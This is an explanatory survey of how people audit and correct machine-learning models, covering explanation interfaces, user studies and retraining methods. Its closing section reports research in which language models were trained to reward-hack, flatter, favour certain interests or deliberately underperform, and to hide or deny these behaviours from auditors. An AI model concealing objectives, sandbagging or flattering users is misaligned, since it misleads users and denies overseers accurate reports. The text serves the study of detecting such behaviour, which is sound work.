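- An overview of errors shows where the model goes wrong. It is often a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, so that each cell counts one kind of right or wrong answer.
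- Grouping puts similar cases side by side. Software can group them by error, by appearance or, as in *Shared Interest* (2022), by how well the model's reasoning matches a person's.
- A query retrieves the cases that match a suspicion, such as all radiographs from scanner A that the model labelled "fracture".
- An edited input lets the auditor change one thing and see whether the output changes.
- A record keeps the evidence for and against each hypothesis, including results the auditor did not expect.

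### A test interface for a bird classifier

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) built an interface with the first three of these parts and watched 18 practitioners use it. They call the interface a design probe, a working tool that helps researchers learn how people might use a technology.

The researchers combined published research with interviews to decide what the interface should contain. They showed practitioners an imaginary scene classifier and asked how they would decide whether it was ready for use. In later sessions they also showed mock-ups of the interface, which they revised after each interview. Eighteen people took part in this stage. Some wanted summaries across many images, because they had been checking their hypotheses one picture at a time. Others struggled with numerical scores, so the researchers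 drew the scores as bars. A few wanted to know what the model would predict without a certain object in the picture. Image editing was too complex to build, so the finished tool only let users search for existing images that lacked the object.

The tool had five tabs:

- The confusion matrix opens a page of examples when the user clicks on a cell. If the cell counts goldfinches labelled as grosbeaks, the page has four columns: that mistake, the reverse mistake, and the correct predictions for each species. Each photograph comes with a heat map and a list of the highlighted features in words.
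- The global tab ranks the features that the heat maps highlight across the whole dataset. The words come from crowdworkers, through the SECA method.
- The query tab searches for a feature or a combination of features and shows which predictions go with it.
- The wiki tab describes how an expert would recognise each species.
- The dashboard puts the main functions on one page.

The global tab gives several scores for each feature. If the heat maps highlight a cactus in 20 of 100 photographs and the model is right about 5 of those 20, the cactus scores 20% for frequency and 25% for correct predictions. Another score measures how strongly the feature is associated with one class.

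The classifier sorted photographs of ten bird species, and the researchers deliberately gave it several flaws by choosing unrepresentative training photographs. Every training photograph of a gila woodpecker included a cactus, and no photograph of another species did. The pine grosbeaks were all males, which are red, although females are yellow. These flaws caused errors on the more varied test photographs. Hooded mergansers, however, appeared on water in both the training and test photographs, so the model could recognise them by the water without making errors that would reveal the flaw.

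### What the practitioners found and missed

Participants were told that a former intern had built the classifier. Each had an hour to examine it and judge whether a company could release it to bird lovers, explaining their actions aloud. They earned one point for explaining a bug and proposing a suitable correction, and half a point for the explanation alone.

Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. The average was 3.5 bugs with corrections, and the most successful participants found seven. The researchers let participants explore freely at first, but later helped them by discussing four specific failures.

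Participants typically investigated a visible error by clicking on a cell of the confusion matrix, comparing the columns and forming a hypothesis. Those who started from heat maps then looked at more heat maps or checked whether the feature appeared in the global list, while those who started from the list checked a few heat maps.

The list was better for finding frequent features, and the photographs were better for understanding rare errors. For example, the list showed that the model associated red with pine grosbeaks. Only the photograph showed that the model had mistaken one American goldfinch for a grosbeak because the brightness of the picture made part of it look red.

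Flaws behind correct predictions were harder to find. Participants tended to forget that a class with high accuracy could depend on the wrong features, and mostly considered this only when the researchers prompted them. Some noticed such a flaw by chance, when the heat maps in a column of correct predictions highlighted something other than the bird. Others saw "water" or "branch" in the global list and realised that a bird classifier should not need it.

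Some participants with little experience of image models found one bug or none because they did not know where to start. Three of the most experienced participants also found one or none, either because they did not want to debug a model by examining its features or because they were looking for problems outside the tool's scope. The paper leaves these three out of its plots, which makes the experienced group look more successful than it was.

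One participant showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. After seeing a few images, this person decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species. Photographs of several species seemed to confirm this, and the participant did not work out which colours or species were affected, or look for other bugs. Other participants assumed that the features highlighted in correct predictions must be the right ones, which would make the cactus look harmless. Only two people asked how the software computed the heat maps.

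The study shows how practitioners combine explanations, but not how much the explanations helped, because nobody examined the classifier without them. Balayn and colleagues suggest that the variety of explanations encouraged people to check their hypotheses, since most interviewees in the earlier study had skipped that step. But those interviewees had only described what they would do with an imaginary model.

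### From a suspicion to a test

The cactus makes a good example of a complete investigation. The following numbers are invented.

The confusion matrix shows that the model recognises only 62 of 100 gila woodpeckers. The auditor opens the photographs and sees that the heat maps cover the cactus in many that the model classified correctly and the wings in many that it misclassified. She suspects that the model recognises the species by the cactus.

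Looking at more heat maps would be a weak test, since they often highlight conspicuous objects that a model ignores. She runs a query instead and finds that the model recognises 54 of the 60 photographs with a cactus (90%) and 8 of the 40 without one (20%). This fits her suspicion, but the photographs with a cactus might also be sharper or taken from closer up.

She therefore writes down what she would expect under each hypothesis before she edits any photographs.

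| Test | If the model relies on the cactus | If the model relies on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Paste a cactus into photographs of other species | Many become "gila woodpecker" | Few change |
| Paste in a tree trunk of the same size | Few become "gila woodpecker" | Few change |
| Paint out the cactus behind gila woodpeckers | The model stops recognising many | The model still recognises most |

She takes 200 photographs of other birds, none of which the model labels "gila woodpecker". When she adds a cactus to each photograph, the model switches to that label for 176 of them, a spurious score of 0.88. When she adds a tree trunk instead, it switches for 12. These results support her suspicion that a cactus is enough to produce the label. She would have had to give up that idea if only 12 had switched with the cactus. If 170 had switched with the trunk, the model would be responding to something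 broader, perhaps any upright object.

The third test needs its own control, because painting out any part of a picture may confuse the model. She should also paint out an equally large area that contains neither the cactus nor the bird.

Someone still has to judge whether the result is a flaw. Balayn and colleagues argue against fully automating the comparison between a model's features and an expert's, using the example of gila woodpeckers, which live among cacti. Relying on cacti to identify the bird may be reasonable, but bird lovers would also want the model to recognise one at a garden feeder.

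### Grouped errors and correct hypotheses

The auditor in this example noticed the cactus by comparing photographs herself. Slice discovery algorithms are meant to save her that work by grouping similar images on which the model often fails. She still has to say what the images in each group, or slice, have in common.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such groups lead people to correct hypotheses. They used a model that detects objects in everyday photographs and did not plant any flaws in it. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs. The algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot produced some of the groups, and the others were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the students described a kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

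The researchers then looked for new photographs that matched each description and calculated

gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on the matching photographs

A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the student's description, out of 20 |
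|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The published standard errors of 7 to 8 points seem to be calculated as if every hypothesis were independent. But each student wrote 12 hypotheses, and three students described each group, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The students' descriptions fitted the two algorithms' groups about equally well (last column), yet their hypotheses were correct much more often with Domino. Across both algorithms, how well a description fitted its group barely correlated with whether the hypothesis was correct. Even when at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, only 60% of the hypotheses were correct.

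Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose an algorithm collects 15 photographs in which the model failed to detect a giraffe behind a tree. The description "giraffes behind trees" fits every photograph in the group, but the model may detect most other giraffes behind trees. An auditor can only find this out by looking at photographs outside the group.

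Three students described each group. For the algorithms' groups, all three descriptions were equivalent in only a quarter of cases and all different in 30%. One person's description is therefore not enough, as with naming concepts.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so charts can show the whole model. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction of a more complex model among the features.

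The task included six common problems, some of which the researchers had added to the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as if filling in missing values. This produced a sharp spike in predicted income at that age.

| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit a present-day use | 10 |
| A few misclassified cases are too little to improve the model | 8 |
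| Age 38 stands in for missing values | 4 |
| Two features contain the same information | 3 |
| Working hours fall into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

In the paper, participants found an average of 2.5 problems each. This is a poor result because the questions pointed to the affected features, and any mention of confusion or a need for more testing counted as success. One participant noticed the spike at 38 but accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular.

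In a follow-up survey, 197 people with machine-learning experience answered questions about the same data and models. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features seemed the most important.

People who saw these false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to mention suspicions, and no less willing to deploy the model. Only about a third of all survey respondents gave the model a neutral or low rating for deployment. Few understood the charts. Only 5.6% accurately described the score in the charts for individual predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart.

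More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. However, the survey had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the charts made people's judgement worse.

### A test of interactive tools

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that group in a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They assigned 119 practitioners to one of five set-ups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the same kind of income model. Two groups had static charts, and two had interactive tools that also let them filter the data, compare cases and edit a person's details to see whether the prediction changed. The researchers had expected these interactive features to make people think more carefully.

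| Set-up | Correct answers | Average time on the questions | Mental effort, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 59% | 19.7 minutes | 4.2 |
| Static charts, additive model | 44% | 3.9 minutes | 3.3 |
| Static charts, SHAP | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 3.5 |
| Interactive, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 minutes | 4.5 |
| Interactive, Google's What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 minutes | 4.7 |

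All four groups with tools did significantly worse than the group without one. The interactive tools took more effort to use than the static charts, with no gain in accuracy. The researchers attribute the results to bounded rationality: people have limited time and attention, so they stop at an answer that seems good enough, and they can get one quickly from a ready-made chart.

The experiment is strong evidence that adding controls does not by itself make people more careful, but weaker evidence that explanations do harm. People in the group without a tool could still get explanations by writing code or opening hints, and they used about three of the five hints. So they differed from the others partly in having to work for their explanations. Some wrong answers were also designed to look right to anyone who glanced at the charts, which people without ready-made charts were less likely to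 do.

The questions also did not ask anyone to find an unknown flaw. Being able to edit an input may help an auditor who suspects a flaw, even if it does not help people answering multiple-choice questions.

### Writing tests with an AI assistant

An auditor can type any input into a language model, so the harder problem is deciding what to try. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) studied people using their tool AdaTest++, in which a second language model suggests test sentences and the person decides whether the audited model passes each one.

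An earlier version, AdaTest, could only suggest tests similar to existing ones. In the new version, the user can also ask for tests in plain language, for example by requesting sentences about friendship. A tree of topics shows how many tests the model has passed and failed in each topic. The user can also mark a result "not sure".

The researchers first watched six experts in algorithmic harms use a prototype. The experts drew on known weaknesses of language models and formed hypotheses from failures. One expert found that a classifier judged "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" to be positive, and wondered whether it misread any sentence that began happily and ended badly. The researchers turned such strategies into request templates, one of which keeps the beginning of a sentence fixed and asks the assistant for many different endings.

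Six other practitioners then used the tool for half an hour each. Three examined a commercial sentiment classifier and found an average of 27.6 failures. The other three examined a question-answering system based on GPT-3 and found an average of 19.6. The assistant wrote 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the question-answering system.

People came up with many of the starting points. One participant began with arithmetic questions because a child's textbook was nearby. Later, the assistant's suggestions prompted new ideas, for example when a question about the legal drinking age in Texas got a wrong answer.

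The study doesn't measure how much the tool helped, because nobody did the same audit without it. Participants found 0.83 failures per minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 reported for the earlier version, although the earlier tasks were simpler. Participants also decided what counted as a failure, and they included opinions, such as naming Radiohead as the best band, as well as plain errors. Both audited systems are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

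An auditor who only asks for more sentences like the one about the wedding may collect dozens of failures without learning whether the order matters. To test that hypothesis, she should also request sentences that begin badly and end happily, and count the ones the model gets right. The tree helps because it keeps the passes beside the failures.

### Remedies for confirmation bias and overload

The best-supported remedy is to make people think before they see the model's answer. In the apartment-price experiments, showing people the model's weights did no measurable harm if they had first written down their own estimates or read a message about what was odd. An auditor rarely has someone to point out the odd cases, but she can write down what would refute her hypothesis before she runs the test. No experiment has shown that this works in an audit.

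Warnings and hints seemed to help in the bird study. Participants reconsidered their conclusions when the researchers warned them that a correct prediction could rest on the wrong feature. Those who were stuck made progress after hearing how others had used the tool. But the interventions were informal and had no comparison group, so any conversation with a researcher might have had the same effect.

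Johnson and colleagues propose that tools should retrieve counter-evidence. After an auditor writes "giraffes behind trees", the tool would show her giraffes behind trees that the model detected. This proposal directly addresses the problem they found, but they did not test it.

It is difficult to prevent overload by showing less. Johnson and colleagues limited each group to 20 photographs to avoid overload, but several participants asked to see more. In the bird study, some people felt overwhelmed at first despite the bars, filters and default settings. Several wanted the tool to suggest what to do next, which the researchers had avoided because it might influence how people worked.

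### Popular features and useful ones

Participants' preferences are a poor guide to which parts an interface should have. In the bird study, all but one person preferred pictures to text, and most liked comparing two species at a time. These comparisons are easy to read but can mislead, because a feature that separates two species may matter little to the model overall. Only half of the participants used the query tab, and its average ratings were lower than those of the dashboard and the confusion matrix. But auditors use queries to find the woodpeckers without a cactus, so a designer who followed the ratings might remove the part that best exposes a wrong hypothesis.

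People's performance provides some evidence for two other choices. Domino's groups led to more correct hypotheses than random errors did. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, people read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's. In the 2024 experiment, however, the two kinds of static chart led to almost the same share of correct answers.

Ease of use may even make users' answers less accurate. In exploratory analyses of the 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues found that accurate answers tended to go with lower confidence, lower usability ratings and more scepticism. This is only a correlation, and the interactive tools were hard to use and unhelpful, so making an interface harder to use is not a solution.

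## Correcting a model through its explanations

Some tools let an auditor correct a model through the same display that revealed its flaw. For example, if she has shown that an arthritis classifier relies on a hospital tag, she can correct it there, which is quicker than asking for better training data and waiting for a new model.

Correcting a model through its explanations only works if the explanation is actionable, meaning that it points to something the user can change and that the change alters the model as the user intended. An ordinary heat map shows the tag without giving the user anything to adjust, and a slider that changes one diagnosis does not change the model.

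*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) argues that users should be able to correct a model by changing its explanation, because people ignore explanations when they see no use for them. Users should also be able to undo a correction and see even its small effects, and the system should never ignore a correction. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys the methods that followed and concludes that no general method yet satisfies all these principles.

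### Editing the words a classifier uses

Kulesza's team built EluciDebug, a prototype that looks like an email program and sorts messages into two topics, such as hockey and baseball. A chart lists the words the classifier uses. Each word has one bar per topic, showing how likely the word is to appear in messages on that topic. Users can add words, remove them, or drag a bar up or down.

Dragging a bar changes a number in the classifier's formula. For each topic, the classifier multiplies the probabilities of the words in a message by the topic's share of all messages, then chooses the topic with the larger result. The probability of word *w* in topic *c* is

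P(*w* | *c*) = (p_wc + F_wc) / (Σp + ΣF)

where F_wc counts how often the word occurs in labelled messages on the topic, and p_wc is an extra count, normally 1, that prevents a probability of zero. The sums cover all the words on the list.

Suppose the list has ten words, which together occur 90 times in the hockey messages, and "goalie" occurs 3 times. The probability of "goalie" is (1 + 3) / (10 + 90), or 4%. If the user drags the bar up and the software raises the extra count for "goalie" from 1 to 9, the probability becomes 12/108, or 11%. The software raises the extra count further as the user labels more messages, so the correction keeps its effect.

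The researchers compared EluciDebug with a version that gave no explanations and accepted only labels. They recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The classifier started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones.

| Average result | Labels only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
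| Accuracy with a short word list (F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

EluciDebug users each added about 35 words to their classifier and removed most of the original ten. Their classifiers did better than the comparison group's when both were limited to a short list of words. When the researchers later recalculated the results using every word, the comparison group's classifiers did better because they had nearly four times as many labels. Editing words therefore helps most when labels are scarce.

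The comparison group lacked both the explanations and the ability to edit words, so the study cannot separate their effects. The difference in understanding is also less impressive than it looks, because EluciDebug users could see a word chart for the imaginary classifier during the test and the other group could not. Most of the difference came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic, and the chart presumably showed the answers to these.

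Participants were also building a classifier to suit a task, and the researchers had not planted a flaw for them to remove. The study shows that laypeople can steer a simple model by editing the words it uses, but it does not show that they can remove a spurious signal.

### Teaching a network what to ignore

A deep network has no single weight for a hospital tag that a user could lower. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) introduced explanatory interactive learning, in which a person instead marks what the model should ignore, and the model is trained further to ignore it. In each round, the software shows an example with the model's prediction and an explanation. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, she marks that part.

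Teso and Kersting turn each mark into new training examples. If the classifier gives the right diagnosis but the explanation highlights the tag, the software makes several copies of the radiograph with the same label and replaces the tag in each with random pixels, so the tag no longer predicts the label in these copies.

Another method, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons", changes the loss that training minimises. For a model with a single score *s*, a simplified version is

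loss = prediction error + λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂*s*/∂*x*_d)²

*x*_d is pixel *d*, and A_d is 1 if a person marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the gradient that a heat map displays, so the penalty grows as the score becomes more sensitive to marked pixels. λ sets the penalty's weight.

An example classifier has two inputs, one for the joint and one for the tag. In the training data, both are +1 for every arthritic knee and −1 for every healthy one. The score is a weighted sum of the two inputs, and a positive score means arthritis. Someone has marked the tag as irrelevant, and λ is 0.1.

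| Weight on the joint | Weight on the tag | Prediction error | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.127 | 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.225 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |

Both versions give every training example the same score, +2 or −2, so the labels don't favor either one. Because of the penalty, though, training will shift the weight from the tag to the joint.

Teso and Kersting tested both methods on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. They added a patch to a corner of each picture. Its shade depended on the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures, so a network that relied on it would fail the test.

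| Correction | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One altered copy per picture | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Five altered copies per picture | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

This is good evidence that both corrections greatly reduced the networks' reliance on the patch, because the researchers measured it on pictures where the patch was useless. But software, not people, supplied the marks in this test, and they were always correct and complete. A real annotator might miss part of the tag or mark part of the joint.

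Even perfect marks do not help every kind of model. In another simulated test, two rules about the colours of pixels fitted all the training pictures equally well, and the marks supported one of them. A linear classifier that tends to use few features moved towards that rule, but a similar classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features hardly changed.

### Changing a single answer

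Marking pixels is awkward when the flaw is easier to name than to outline. A concept bottleneck model first scores a set of concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then calculates its answer from those scores alone. A person can read the scores and, in many versions, change them.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested what happens when people correct a model through its concept explanations. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions with help from such a model. They could move a slider for any of 22 concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale", and see whether the model's diagnosis changed. In a second study, 104 laypeople played blackjack with a model that suggested moves, and about half of them had sliders.

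Seven of the doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes, only 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. Neither study found that the sliders significantly improved people's accuracy. The studies could easily have missed a small benefit, especially with so few doctors, and participants chose whether to use the sliders.

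Earlier research had found that a concept bottleneck model becomes more accurate when software replaces its wrong concept scores with the true ones. The doctors' changes generally left the concept scores at least as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses did not improve overall. The doctors may not have adjusted the concepts that affected its diagnoses. Changes did help with a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made worse, perhaps because it had more errors to correct.

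Correcting a diagnosis with a slider would not repair the model, because the change affects only the current case. If the model treats a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, it will do so again with the next patient whose photograph contains one. The sliders are more useful to an auditor for experiments, in which she moves them to find out which concepts affect the diagnosis.

### Removing a concept from the model

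*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes a way to make the correction permanent. A person looks through the model's concepts and marks the spurious ones. The software removes them by setting their weights to zero, then retrains the model.

Removing concepts may not be enough to correct a model. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, as "duck-like body" would if it also responded to water around the bird. The model may also have relied so heavily on the removed concepts that it performs badly without them. Ordinary retraining could bring the flaw back, because the training data still contain the pattern that caused it.

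Their method, CBDebug, therefore changes the data before retraining. It uses the model's own scores for the marked concepts to estimate which pictures contain them. It then gives more weight to pictures that break the spurious pattern. To calculate the weights, the software shuffles the labels, which destroys any link between concept and label, and trains a small classifier to tell real combinations from shuffled ones. If η is the estimated probability that a combination comes from the shuffled set, the picture's weight is

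*u* = η / (1 − η)

If a dataset has 500 waterbirds, 475 of them on water, and 500 landbirds, 475 of them on land, shuffling the backgrounds among the birds would make each combination occur about 250 times. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 250/475, or about 0.53, and a waterbird on land gets 250/25, or 10. Each combination then has the same total weight, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

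A few pictures with very large weights can make training unstable. CBDebug therefore also alters some of the pictures that fit the spurious pattern, while keeping their labels. For example, it blends an image of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

### Six debugging sessions

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts for CBDebug. Each worked on two tasks, telling waterbirds from landbirds and cats from dogs, with two kinds of model. The concepts were recurring patches of the training images in one kind and words in the other. The students' instructions included a warning that the models had learned spurious patterns, along with the wolf and snow example, so the sessions tested correction after a warning rather than discovery of an unknown flaw.

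The researchers judged each model by its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of test images divided by class and background. A model that relies on water to recognise waterbirds will probably be least accurate for waterbirds on land. The table gives the averages.

| Treatment | Birds, patches | Cats and dogs, patches | Birds, words | Cats and dogs, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
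| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug did better than removal or ordinary retraining in all four cases. Its most striking gain, from 25.8% to 51.9%, still left the model of little use for its worst group, because random guessing between two classes would be right half the time. The result also varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Changing the weights without altering any pictures gave 55.6% for the same model, so the data do not show that altering them helped there.

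The students' average agreement about which patches were spurious was 98% for birds and 82% for cats and dogs. For words, agreement was only 51% and 45%, respectively. A word such as "bamboo" is easy to read, but people may disagree about whether a classifier should use it.

In a separate experiment without people, GPT-3.5-turbo, an AI model that is now very old, marked the word concepts. Using these marks, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy for birds to 58.3%. The experiment tested correction, and it left GPT-3.5-turbo little to discover because the instructions told it to mark anything that was not a physical attribute of the object.

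### Rewriting the model's rules

By marking a concept, users can specify what a model should ignore, but not what it should do instead. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let people rewrite the explanation as a set of rules. Their tool, CoExplain, summarises a small neural network as a decision tree, a flowchart of questions such as whether a house has more than three bedrooms. Users can add, delete or rearrange the questions, and the software converts the edited tree into an equivalent network. They can also have the tool improve their thresholds or reorganise the tree by training on data.

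The study had 43 participants, recruited through a university mailing list, and used datasets on income, house prices and heart disease. To create a conflict between the model and the guideline given to participants, the researchers trained the original model on one part of each dataset and based the guideline on another part, where different rules applied. One group could only read the model's rules, another could edit them by hand, and a third could edit them with the tool's help.

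| Average result | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with the tool's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the original training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on data that fit the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Time spent editing | None | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The edits made the model better on one kind of data and worse on the other, although the overall difference between groups on the guideline data was not statistically significant and varied with the task. Whether the edits corrected the model depends on which data resemble the cases it will be used on. An edit can bring a model in line with an auditor's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong, as when she deletes a genuine medical sign because she thinks it is spurious.

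People who could edit were much better at predicting the model's outputs. With the rules in view, they got 88% to 94% right, depending on the task and tool, compared with 62% to 77% for readers. But they were predicting a model they had helped write, while the readers were predicting one that conflicted with their guideline. The result therefore does not show that editing would help people understand a model they received from somebody else.

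The tool's suggestions saved time and recovered some accuracy, and users accepted about 90% of them. But the suggestions can also undermine an audit. One participant noticed that the tool kept removing the age of the house from his rules, and he considered just accepting the change. If the training data contained a spurious signal, the same process could restore a shortcut that the user had deleted. Users can reduce this risk by locking a threshold or requiring the new tree to stay close to their own, but this also leaves less room for improvement.

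### When the shortcut takes another form

A model's explanation can look right after a correction even though the model still uses the shortcut. The gradient penalty directly reduces the values that a gradient heat map shows for the marked pixels. A clean map afterwards confirms that training reduced those values, but it is not independent evidence that the model has stopped using the shortcut. Gradients measure only the effect of very small changes, so the model's output might still change if the whole tag were removed.

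The model may also switch to another irrelevant feature that nobody marked. For example, the tiny arthritis classifier could have a third input, a slight difference in brightness from the hospital's scanner. Like the tag, it is +1 for every arthritic knee and −1 for every healthy one. A classifier with a weight of 2 on this brightness input and 0 on the others has a prediction error of 0.127 and no penalty. The classifier that uses the joint has the same loss, so the correction does not steer training toward the joint over the brightness.

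Something similar happened in the experiments with birds. For one model, the original top concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After removal and ordinary retraining, the waterbird list included "water" and the landbird list included "bamboo". With CBDebug, the top five concepts for both classes described only birds. Enouen and Galhotra's average worst-group accuracy for models of this kind was still only about 52%, so the model may not be as repaired as these concepts suggest. A concept called "olive upper tail" might partly respond to green leaves, and a reader could not tell this from its name.

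A reassuring explanation can also make people less cautious. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same sequence of predictions but varied the explanations. Six students believed the system had learned the correct rule when they saw no explanations, and 11 believed it when the highlighted pixels gradually settled on the right places. This extra trust is misplaced if the explanation improves but the model does not.

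To check a correction, an auditor tests the corrected model on new data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Suppose nearly all the arthritic knees in the training data came from hospital A, which tags its radiographs and has its own scanner, and nearly all the healthy knees came from hospital B. The auditor collects new radiographs of 100 arthritic and 100 healthy knees from each hospital. She measures accuracy separately for each of the four groups, and also pastes the tag into untagged radiographs to calculate the spurious score.

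| What the corrected model relies on | Effect of pasting in the tag | Accuracy in the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| The tag | Many diagnoses change | Low for arthritic knees from B and healthy knees from A |
| The scanner | Few diagnoses change | Low for arthritic knees from B and healthy knees from A |
| The joint | Few diagnoses change | Similar in all four groups |

Pasting in the tag is not enough on its own because it leaves the scanner's traces in place. The clothing experiment has the same limit because it randomized only the known patch. The four groups can reveal that a model relies on the scanner because they separate the hospital from the diagnosis, whichever trace of the hospital the model uses.

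Accuracy could also differ between the groups because one hospital sees milder cases. The auditor should therefore run the same test on the original model and on a copy that received the same amount of extra training without the correction. If accuracy on the weak groups improves only in the corrected model, the correction probably caused the improvement. The retraining must not use the new radiographs.

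She can only form groups for shortcuts she has thought of. Some of the new radiographs should therefore come from a third hospital that supplied no training data, where shortcuts based on the first two hospitals are likely to fail.

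## Audits of language models for hidden behaviour

An auditor can ask a language model, unlike an image classifier, whether it has an unwanted behaviour. But the answer may be false, and the behaviour may appear only in conversations about one subject or with one kind of user. Researchers therefore plant hidden behaviours in language models, train the models not to disclose them, and count how often auditors find them.

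### Four human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a language model. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. The researchers also trained the model to conceal it. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) says that separate teams then searched for the objective using interpretability and prompting tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the four teams knew the answer in advance and that three found it.

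People can therefore find a hidden objective in a language model whose answers don't reveal it. Their success rate is much less certain, because three successes among four teams are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to show which tools led to success, since teams differ in experience and luck.

The same people can't repeat such an audit with a different tool, because by then they know what the model is hiding. Results from one hidden behaviour also may not apply to another. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025) with models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could only exchange text with these models could not identify them.

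### An AI investigator and 56 models

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each audit with no memory of the previous one. Its results measure how well this agent audits models and don't directly measure how well people would.

The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, with four versions for each of 14 behaviours. Some of the behaviours show up in almost any conversation, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

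Half of the 56 models learned their hidden behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed that behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour, half of them more thoroughly than the rest.

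The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under audit and set that model's general instructions, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

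Three of the tools let the investigator change how the audited model produced text, by having it continue a plain document, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with particular words. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote many varied inputs, ran them and returned the results.

| What the AI investigator had in addition to chat | Audits with a correct guess |
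|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Document continuation, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The same three tools that were useless without assistance performed best of all with it. The improvement apparently came from the large and varied set of inputs, which the investigator didn't produce on its own.

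### Tools that work inside the model

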